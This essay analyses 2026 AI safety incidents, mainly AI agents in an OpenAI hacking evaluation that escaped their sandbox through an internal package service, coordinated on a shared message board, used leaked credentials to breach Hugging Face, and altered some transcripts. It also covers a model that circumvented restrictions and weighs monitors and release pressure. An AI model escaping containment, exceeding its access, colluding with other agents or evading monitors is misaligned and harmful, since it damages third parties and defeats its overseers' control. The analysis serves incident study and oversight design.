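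On January 9, X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had opened a formal investigation into X. California's attorney general began investigating xAI on January 14. On January 26, the European Commission opened proceedings, partly to determine whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks before deploying it in the EU.

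The Commission's question is a legal version of the second of the four tests. If X had a duty to assess the risks first, investigators can demand the assessment and check when the company wrote it. Outsiders could not do this for GPT-4o or o3.

A tester could have found the fault in minutes by uploading a photograph and asking Grok to undress the person in it. Any competent review would have included that request, since sexual deepfakes were already among the best-known abuses of image generators. xAI also had a specific warning in August 2025, when a reporter at The Verge found that Grok's video tool would make nude clips of Taylor Swift.

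Haste is not the most likely explanation for a fault this obvious. No public evidence shows that a deadline cut a review short, and xAI had more than four months after the August report to add a filter. Its rules banned pornographic depictions of real people, yet it sold a "spicy" mode that made sexual content. The company may have trusted its filters too much, or accepted the risk because other people would suffer most of the harm. Pre-launch test results would help show which. If testers had reported the fault and managers launched anyway, overconfidence would be a poor explanation.

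### Anthropic's two exposures

In March 2026, Anthropic twice published material by accident. On March 26, Fortune reported that the company had left almost 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. They included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not yet released and considered a serious cybersecurity risk. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up the software it uses to publish its website. The software made uploaded files public unless someone marked them private.

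Five days later, Anthropic released an update to its programming tool, Claude Code, that included a file anyone could use to reconstruct the tool's source code. About 512,000 lines became public, and copies spread before the company could withdraw the update. Anthropic called it a packaging mistake caused by human error and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, blamed a manual step in the release process and said the team should have automated it better. An early version of the tool had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

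Neither explanation mentions a deadline, and nothing public ties either exposure to haste. The draft announcement became public because of a default setting, not because anyone was rushing to publish it. A safety review of the models would not have caught either mistake, because both were in ordinary publishing systems. The exposures still affect how far one should trust a lab's security, because a company that planned to guard its most dangerous models against skilled thieves had failed at simpler tasks. But the model files did not leak, and labs usually protect those much more heavily than a website.

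Frequent releases can make a mistake like the second one more likely even if nobody hurries. Suppose one software update in 500 includes a file it shouldn't. A team would have about a 10% chance of making at least one such mistake in a year if it released weekly, and about a 52% chance if it released daily. A team that releases daily therefore needs a more reliable process to be as safe as one that releases weekly. An automated check that stops any update containing a forbidden file takes seconds, so in this case the team could become safer without slowing down.

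### The model OpenAI took back from its staff

OpenAI gave some of its staff a valuable model for long-running tasks, then withdrew it. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI explained in July 2026 that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one case it posted results on a public site, although its user had told it to share them only on an internal channel.

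OpenAI would probably not have found the problem by running its pre-deployment tests for longer, because it had designed them for models that worked on shorter tasks. Many of its safeguards also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of actions that each looked harmless but added up to something nobody would have approved.

Staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks. They also built a monitor that follows an entire task and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI then restored limited access. By July 20 the model had been back in use for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious attempts to get around the new safeguards.

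This is good evidence that a lab under heavy competitive pressure can stop using a valuable model when it sees a problem. It also supports releasing in stages, since a small group of monitored users found faults that the tests had missed. But the pause was easier than delaying a launch, because OpenAI had no customers waiting for the model and, as far as is known, no public date to miss. OpenAI also gave no dates for the pause, so outsiders can't tell how much work it gave up. In August it made a more visible sacrifice by pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

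The evidence that the new safeguards worked is more limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the monitor running. The monitor caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. But the model does not always repeat itself, so some replays may not have included the original misbehaviour. The replays also all started from failures that staff already knew about, whereas the model had first caused trouble by finding ways around restrictions that nobody had thought to test.

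## The Hugging Face incident, decision by decision, May to July 2026

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). The rest ran on other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

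Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks requires a model to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they could still install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally with internet access. The agents found flaws in this service and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

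*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), carried out with the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first thought they were after the test solutions. They already knew how to produce the flags, but expected the scorer to reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

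The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained keys to other parts of the company's systems, including its staff messaging platform.

Most of what outsiders know about the decisions of OpenAI's staff comes from a technical report and the blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), both of which the company published on August 26. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the report contains no reasoning by OpenAI employees, and METR investigated only the agents. Outsiders therefore know much more about what staff did than about why they did it.

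| Date (UTC) | Event | Staff response | Days before the July 19 alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | None reported | 54 |
| June 27 | A security tool flags agents scanning the network | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 22 |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken over Artifactory | They take it offline, patch it and rebuild it | 14 |
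| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume | | 12 |
| July 8 | Agents regain outside access | None reported | 11 |
| July 11–13 | Agents breach Hugging Face | None reported | 8 to 6 |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual use of credentials | Responders begin stopping the runs | 0 |

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. The 54 days are approximate because the company dates the first observation only to around May 26. To prevent the breach, OpenAI had to act before July 11, about 46 days after the first observation, 14 days after the June alert and four days after the restart.

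### Late May: a team sees the message board

The incident began on May 8, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in a training run a task that needed files from the internet, which the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get online through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. On May 12, an agent in another run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, some had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using this message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

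OpenAI's technical report does not identify the team, mention any action it took, or state whether it told anyone else. The team may have mistaken what it saw for ordinary reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by a route its developers did not intend. OpenAI calls fighting this "a constant effort", and most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. A note asking for a missing file could easily have seemed like another such shortcut.

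In a more serious episode on the same day, agents in an unrelated research project found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July breach, and it is not known whether anyone noticed at the time. Anyone who did would have learned more than six weeks before the breach that OpenAI's agents would use strangers' credentials on Hugging Face.

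Stopping everything in May would have been disruptive, because the misbehaviour was occurring in training runs and many research projects relied on Artifactory for their software. With less disruption, staff could have removed the broken tasks, closed the route to the internet and searched other runs for the same behaviour.

The delay also affected the next model. On June 11, OpenAI began training the "highly persistent" research model that later led the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model trained while the message board and internet access were both available. When OpenAI analysed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them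 for it.

About 16 days passed between the team's observation and the start of that training. Closing both routes in that time would have given the model fewer chances to learn these habits. The model would probably have learned some of them anyway, because OpenAI also found rewarded cheating that did not involve Artifactory.

### June 27: the run continues

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, June 27, a security tool raised an alert when it detected something scanning the research network, and responders traced the scanning to the test and the message board.

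In OpenAI's report, the on-call staff "advised" that the run need not stop, which leaves open whether somebody else made the final decision.

The responders' reasons are unknown. They may have concluded that the test was working, since an alert about hacking is hard to interpret when the company has asked its models to hack. But they had found agents scanning OpenAI's network and sending messages to other agents. ExploitGym gives each agent its own target and requires neither activity. The responders apparently did not discover that agents had taken over Artifactory the day before, since OpenAI first mentions staff finding this on July 5.

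OpenAI has not estimated what it would have lost by stopping in June, but its response a week later suggests that a similar stop would have delayed testing by about two days. It found the takeover on July 5 and was running cybersecurity tests again by July 7. Stopping in June may also have been awkward, because in August OpenAI was still building tools to halt evaluations quickly across the company.

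Those two days seem minor compared with the disruption that followed. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model and others derived from it. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Staff could not have foreseen the full extent of the disruption in June, but they knew that agents were operating outside their task.

Stopping the run without investigating would not have been enough, because the agents later escaped through a different flaw from the one they exploited in June, and the model's habits would have remained. A proper investigation could have uncovered the takeover eight days earlier, when responders could still have read the message board.

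### July 5 to 7: repair and restart

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage. During the recovery on July 5, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. A rebuilt version was online about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog, on July 6, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7.

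According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. At least two groups inside the company had information these leaders needed, since the unnamed team had seen the board in May and responders had found it on June 27. The rebuild wiped the board from the live service, though the stored copy presumably still contained the messages.

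The evidence available to the leaders looked like a conventional security problem, in which an intruder exploits a flaw and engineers fix it. The message board would have suggested instead that a model kept looking for ways out and sharing them with other agents. Patching a flaw does much less about that behavior, because the model can look for another one.

The July 7 restart is more troubling than the speed of the repair. OpenAI had blocked known routes and restricted what agents could request from Artifactory, but it sent the research model back to the same test with the same reduced safeguards. It also kept the tasks most likely to cause trouble, the 198 out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved. ExploitGym's creators had suspected that some were impossible. In July, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about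 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

A model that suddenly solved one of the unsolved tasks would have shown an important new ability, which was a reason to keep them. But OpenAI could have run them separately, under closer supervision.

OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or given a deadline for the results. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the rules were unclear in July. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report in which two employees describe pressure to keep tests moving. However, their warnings dated from months before the breach, and the quoted passage does not mention this restart.

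The decision to restart ExploitGym has the most direct link to the breach. METR traces the attack to runs that OpenAI launched on or after July 7. If OpenAI had kept ExploitGym off for another week, those agents would not have attacked Hugging Face on July 11, though a later restart under the same conditions could still have led to a similar attack.

On June 27, OpenAI staff examined a sign of danger, found an explanation and carried on, much as Vaughan described NASA doing with O-ring damage. But NASA's managers discussed the same damage repeatedly and formally accepted it. At OpenAI, different groups saw different parts of the problem, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone put them together before the breach. The June 27 responders knew more about how the agents were behaving, while the July 5 responders knew more about how far the agents had got.

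### July 8 to 13: the breach

Agents reached the outside internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, no more than about a day after tests resumed. By that evening they had a new message board. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to get online, but the agent found a way around them. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the blocked attempt raised an alert.

On July 10, an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's own servers. That afternoon, they ran their first command there. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

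OpenAI reports no alert to its staff between July 8 and July 13. Without one, nobody had an obvious occasion to reconsider the restart. Meanwhile, METR's data show the company starting new batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of these agents joined the board.

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), according to Tom's Hardware. Many of the agents' runs had also stopped early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish. There is no sign that OpenAI stopped them on purpose.

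### July 19 to 21: the alert and the disclosure

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to check whether the attack had affected its own data.

The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, about 5 a.m. in San Francisco. It concerned unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI, where agents were still attacking the company's own research systems. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the machines beneath their sandbox.

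All three alerts came on weekends (Saturday, June 27; Sunday, July 5; and Sunday, July 19), which may help explain the delay. OpenAI has not published how many people were on duty. Its responders also had no reason yet to connect the alert with Hugging Face, and may have treated it as less urgent than it was.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20. It found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left on another company's service and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and its investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

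OpenAI disclosed the hack within about a day of learning of it, which is fast for an incident this complicated. Tom's Hardware reported that the company took ten days to admit the hack, but OpenAI did not know about it for almost all of that time.

In the first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the July 19 alert, but the account left out the May observation, the June alert and the takeover that responders found on July 5. It was preliminary, and its writers may not have known about all three. Willison's timeline of the August talk includes the outage but not the May observation or the June alert, both of which were in the technical report three weeks later.

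OpenAI also accepted more blame in its August 26 blog post than in the report from the same day. In the report, the company wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post used "should" instead of "could". "Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should" implies that staff had enough evidence to act.

Security specialists were harsher. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes one of its advisers, Jessica Hebenstreit, who thought the details put OpenAI "in a worse light" and pointed to missing controls that could have prevented the breach. The incident was a failure of prevention as well as response, since agents had escaped the sandbox before any response could begin.

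Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee that opened an investigation, called OpenAI's failure to take stronger action "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details. He sent Altman 16 questions to answer by October 1 (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Hawley also said that Altman had declined to testify at a hearing on September 30 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Answers under oath could supply the names and reasoning missing from the report.

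### Safeguards that customers had and the test did not

The case for leaving OpenAI's product safeguards out of this test was much better for some than for others.

| Safeguard | What it does | Case for leaving it out of a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Block dangerous hacking requests | Strong, because they would block the test itself |
| Product instructions | Tell the model to stay within its task | Moderate, because they might make it too cautious |
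| Automatic reviewer | Checks risky actions before they run | Moderate, because it would need to know which attacks the test allows |
| Reasoning monitors | Read the model's written reasoning and actions, and alert staff | Weak, because they need not change what the model does |

In its July 21 statement, OpenAI said it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. Those safeguards included the monitor it had built for the long-running model it withdrew from its staff. The test's purpose is a good reason to leave off classifiers but a poor reason to leave off a monitor that only alerts people, since watching a model doesn't stop a test from measuring everything it can do. Pachocki's later explanation, that OpenAI had underestimated the model, better accounts for the missing monitors.

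Before the incident, OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its major training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company had concentrated them on coding work, so it monitored a hacking test with reduced safeguards less than its employees' routine use of coding agents.

In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its product instructions and supporting software could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. If the same reduction had applied to every agent in July, about seven would have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven might still have been enough, because one agent could find a weakness and pass it on, though each would have had far fewer others to work with.

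The experiments also can't show how agents would have behaved if the message board had influenced them. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". OpenAI also hasn't published the instructions that the July agents received, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Without those instructions, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay away from other companies' systems.

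### Would today's monitors have prevented it?

OpenAI claims that if its current reasoning monitors had been running in July, they would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not check this claim, which was outside the scope of its investigation.

A monitor would probably have noticed something, because the agents often described what they were doing in plain terms. One wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Another refused to join because the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking".

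A monitor would also have had many agents to catch, since more than 50 found the board within a few hours of its first message. Even with only a 5% chance of catching each agent, it would have had a 92% chance of catching at least one if its misses were independent. The misses probably wouldn't be independent, because agents running on the same model tend to write in similar ways, but the monitor still would not have needed to be very good.

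The claim that the monitor would have given more than a day's warning is less well supported. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitor's recall (the share of misbehaviour it catches) for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. The improved monitor should therefore do well on this incident, but that is poor evidence of how it would handle a new kind of misbehaviour, or of how the version available in July would have done.

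OpenAI also gave no figure for false alarms, which matter a lot in a test where agents are supposed to write about breaking into software. Suppose a monitor catches all of the first 50 agents and wrongly flags 1% of 20,000 others. Staff get 250 alerts, one in five real, and someone who reads ten at random has about an 89% chance of seeing a real one. If the monitor wrongly flags 10%, staff get 2,050 alerts and the chance falls to about 22%.

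Tampering could be another weakness. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both could be correct if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR examined.

OpenAI could test its claim more convincingly by running its early-July version of the monitor on the same transcripts, mixed with transcripts of agents that behaved properly. It could then publish when the first alert would have come and how many false alerts the monitor would have raised. Agents first reached the internet more than three days before they extracted data from Hugging Face, so a monitor that gave one day's warning of the extraction might still have missed much of the early activity.

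An early alert would have prevented the breach only if someone had then stopped the run. Stopping it took more than five and a half hours on July 19, which would have been fast enough with a day's warning. On June 27, staff received an alert, traced it to the right test, found the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause a run after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Without that rule, staff alerted on July 9 could also have let the run continue.

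## Did release pressure cause the Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI let a hacking test continue on June 27, 2026, and restarted it on July 7, but it has not published the reasons for either decision. Evidence about motive comes mostly from employees who describe pressure to ship and from executives who admit they misjudged their models.

### The emails about monitoring

The most specific evidence of release pressure is a New York Times article by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, which Business Standard and The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of how advanced they were. Executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so that the models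 could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

The employees' emails deserve more weight than an ordinary warning to executives because they identified the weakness that mattered. ExploitGym was the kind of test the employees described, and its agents spent days attacking another company without OpenAI noticing. The employees also wrote before the breach, so hindsight can't have influenced what they wrote. A warning is unremarkable by itself. If 500 people at a lab work closely enough with its models to notice problems, and each sends executives one warning every ten years, executives receive about 50 a year, and after almost any accident someone could find one that seems to have predicted it.

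The connection to the decisions of June and July is weaker. On June 11, a month before the breach, OpenAI began training the research model behind most of the attack, so emails sent months earlier were presumably about other models. The Times cites messages it viewed as its source for the employees' concerns, but it is less clear whether its reporters also saw the executives' reply or heard about it from the employees.

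A Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), includes OpenAI's response. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised that it needed to improve faster. In that account, he neither confirms nor denies the exchange about release dates.

Speed is an odd reason for leaving out a monitor, because a monitor works while a test runs and needn't make the test longer. The extra work is in connecting the monitor and checking its alerts. Checking 250 alerts at 15 minutes each would take about 63 hours, or one day for eight people. A lab might not spare them just before a launch, when its security staff are busy, but executives who considered an escape a serious possibility would probably have found eight people. If the employees described the reply accurately,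 it suggests overconfidence as well as haste, because the executives had received a specific warning and apparently didn't think it worth a small delay.

### Years of complaints about speed

Other staff describe a general preference for speed. In Wired's *The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI* (August 2026), employees said that competition to ship had crowded out safety and security. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

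Elana Widmann, another OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in security.

Most of these complaints were about theft by outsiders, including foreign governments. One was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could read the technical details of projects they didn't work on. OpenAI told AsiaOne that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared one does not contain the numbers that determine how its models behave. But an escaping agent can exploit some of the same weaknesses as a thief. According to OpenAI's technical report, many research jobs shared one Artifactory credential, and in June agents found a flaw that let them use it to gain administrator access.

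The complaints are old, which counts against blaming the breach on one launch in the summer of 2026. If OpenAI had neglected security since before it had a popular product, no single deadline can explain the neglect. A long habit of putting speed first could still have contributed to the breach, but that is harder to prove because there is no specific review deadline to point to.

Obsolete's *The AI race was already out of control* offers a more specific motive, arguing that OpenAI's recklessness has to be understood in light of the fact that it had fallen behind Anthropic. The timing fits, but Anthropic disclosed escapes by its own models in the same year, so a lab doesn't have to be behind to have this kind of failure. Researchers at both companies accuse management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to an Axios report summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic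 researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. These accusations make competition a more plausible cause across the industry, but they add no evidence about what happened at OpenAI in July.

The Times also described how OpenAI responded to outside warnings. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems using an Anthropic model. OpenAI at first questioned their methods, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, disparaged their efforts in a shared Slack channel. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. The report made little progress until one of the foundation's researchers, Patrick Wardle, directly contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI.

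Neither case involved a launch date. The reaction to Hacktron looks like misplaced confidence or defensiveness, and the September delay could mean OpenAI had too few people reading reports. Joshua Saxe, of the security company Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's defences were about what one would expect from a research lab that had grown extremely fast and concentrated on beating its competitors. Saxe was judging from outside, but rapid growth could lead to both a dismissive reply and an unread report without anyone deciding to take a risk.

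According to 凤凰网, employees said that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Brockman's explanation of the breach is therefore stronger evidence than a general company statement would be.

### The sandbox OpenAI didn't attack first

Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the breach showed OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". Pachocki had given much the same explanation for the missing monitors. These admissions from two of OpenAI's most senior people are good evidence that the company made this mistake. But it is also about the least embarrassing mistake they could admit to, since it implies that OpenAI's models are better than OpenAI thought. Most of Brockman's post is advice to other companies on defending themselves with AI, including OpenAI's own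 security tools. Admitting that executives had dismissed a warning to ship on time would have been much more damaging.

OpenAI already knew that its models were good at hacking. In February it had rated one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex, High for cybersecurity, and it was discussing a programme to give trusted defenders access to its models' hacking abilities. But it seems to have underestimated how well those abilities would work against its own network.

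In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked why OpenAI, having seen the danger in February, had not used a model to check whether its sandbox was secure. Brockman answered that the test did have a sandbox. He added that in the first quarter of 2026 OpenAI had started thinking about a new one, designed from first principles to be as secure as cloud infrastructure allowed, and that some of its best engineers had then built it.

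Brockman did not say when the new sandbox was finished or why ExploitGym ran without it. Either OpenAI had a safer place for the test by July and didn't use it, or it ran a hacking test in an environment it was already building a replacement for. People at the company had recognised months earlier that it would need stronger containment, so the failure wasn't only a lack of foresight. The remaining question is why that containment wasn't in place for this test.

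Brockman also argued that searching for weaknesses earlier would have achieved much less, because the models of a couple of months before were much less capable. But in June, agents running on the models OpenAI had at the time took control of Artifactory through a previously unknown flaw. If they could find the flaw while trying to get around a test, they could probably have found it if OpenAI had asked them to look for weaknesses.

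Looking for problems in Artifactory would also have taken little effort. Brockman describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to assess his personal website after the incident. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes. Artifactory is far more complicated than a simple website, but OpenAI could have spent days on the job.

Brockman told Stratechery a story about chip design that shows how a deadline and trust in a model can work together. About a month before a deadline for OpenAI's own chip, a model had improved parts of the design. Instead of spending the month working out what it had done, the engineers let it search for more improvements and read the changes afterwards. This was sensible because they could verify separately that the design was correct. OpenAI had no equally reliable check on whether ExploitGym's agents were staying inside their sandbox.

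### Had the models reached "Critical"?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level. Within days of the disclosure, several AI safety advocates argued that the models involved had already reached it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

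- It finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems, without human help.
- It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that "a plain reading" put the models over the Critical threshold, since they had spent a weekend trying different attacks on Hugging Face and combining unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, agreed that the research model seemed to qualify as Critical and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach fell short of Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating but promised a technical report.

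Johnson conceded that the wording left room for doubt, because the flaws exploited in this attack might not cover every level of severity. The wording might require, for instance, a flaw that gives deep control of a computer's operating system. The August technical report reduced that doubt by showing that agents took full control of at least one Hugging Face machine, but they may have used stolen credentials and weak settings rather than an operating system flaw.

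The second route is also debatable. An expert quoted by Scientific American said that the agent had not invented a wholly new method of hacking. The attack stood out because the agent combined several vulnerabilities and kept going into a live system. It was new only if a new combination of known techniques counts as new.

Another difficulty is that the framework rates models, whereas about 700 agents joined this attack. One agent alone might be capable of much less than 700 together. But OpenAI's testers are supposed to give a model the best supporting software available, and a shared message board could reasonably count as part of that software.

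On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which is not the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But according to the technical report, another model from the Astra family took part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems that set off the July 19 alert.

Even a clear Critical rating after the breach would reveal little about its cause, because overconfidence depends on what OpenAI believed beforehand, and the company ran ExploitGym partly to find out how capable its models were. The rules for the High level matter more because they already applied. In February, critics accused OpenAI of failing to give GPT-5.3-Codex the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires at that level. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not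 shown this ability.

By July, that reply no longer worked as a defence. OpenAI had already withdrawn staff access to a long-running model because the model kept finding ways around restrictions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days. OpenAI's reading in February was that a model with High hacking ability and that much independence needed the safeguards before large-scale internal use.

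The company could argue that running a test does not count as internal use. If so, nobody broke the rule, but the rule did not cover a strong model working with the fewest protections. This narrow reading saves time, which would suit a company under pressure to ship, but it would also seem natural to people who sincerely believed their models were safe enough. Nothing in the February dispute shows which was the case.

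### Other explanations

The best argument against release pressure as a cause is that OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so no launch date for that model can have hurried the test. The argument isn't conclusive, because OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol and planned to sell Astra, and work on those models presumably used many of the same staff and systems. A deadline for either one could have left the test short of supervision, but no public evidence shows that this happened in July.

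Several of the flaws the agents exploited were also unknown to OpenAI, and a longer review might have missed them. But OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into software, and a sandbox for such tests has to contain a model that finds an unknown flaw, or at least raise an alarm. The agents also relied on ordinary carelessness, such as credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public.

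OpenAI's technical report focuses more on the models' behaviour, attributing the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their original goal. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, gives the more general explanation that models will pursue a goal by any means available unless developers explicitly train them not to. He also thinks competition leaves companies with little incentive to adopt safety controls unless their rivals do.

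No one foresaw the incident, but it was foreseeable. The combination may have been new, but people had already noticed each part of it. ExploitGym's creators suspected that some tasks were impossible. OpenAI had seen an earlier model persist in getting around restrictions, and one of its teams had seen the message board in May.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to blaming the technology. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher, stressed that the models had apparently carried out the hack without human direction. They can both be right, since people set the conditions of the test and the agents then did things that nobody had asked for. OpenAI said it switched off the safeguards to measure hacking ability. That reason involves neither haste nor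 overconfidence, but it doesn't explain why monitors were missing.

Poor communication explains the July 7 restart at least as well as haste or overconfidence does. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board, and people who lack an important fact can make a bad decision without being rushed or overconfident. Reorganisation can make such gaps more likely, but whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI maintains that it still exists.

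Some criticism from inside OpenAI is too general to support one of these explanations over another. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who called for cultural change, wrote, "We (like everyone else) are not where we want and need to be." The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* cites this as an example of unusual candour. Barak acknowledges a shortfall but doesn't identify its cause, and "like everyone else" spreads the responsibility across the industry. A safety employee's resignation from OpenAI in October is even weaker evidence, because a departure three months after the breach reveals little about the decisions that led to it.

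### Applying the four tests

The first test is whether OpenAI set a release date before the review ended. The executives' reply to the two employees suggests that it did for some releases, but no public evidence connects a particular date to ExploitGym.

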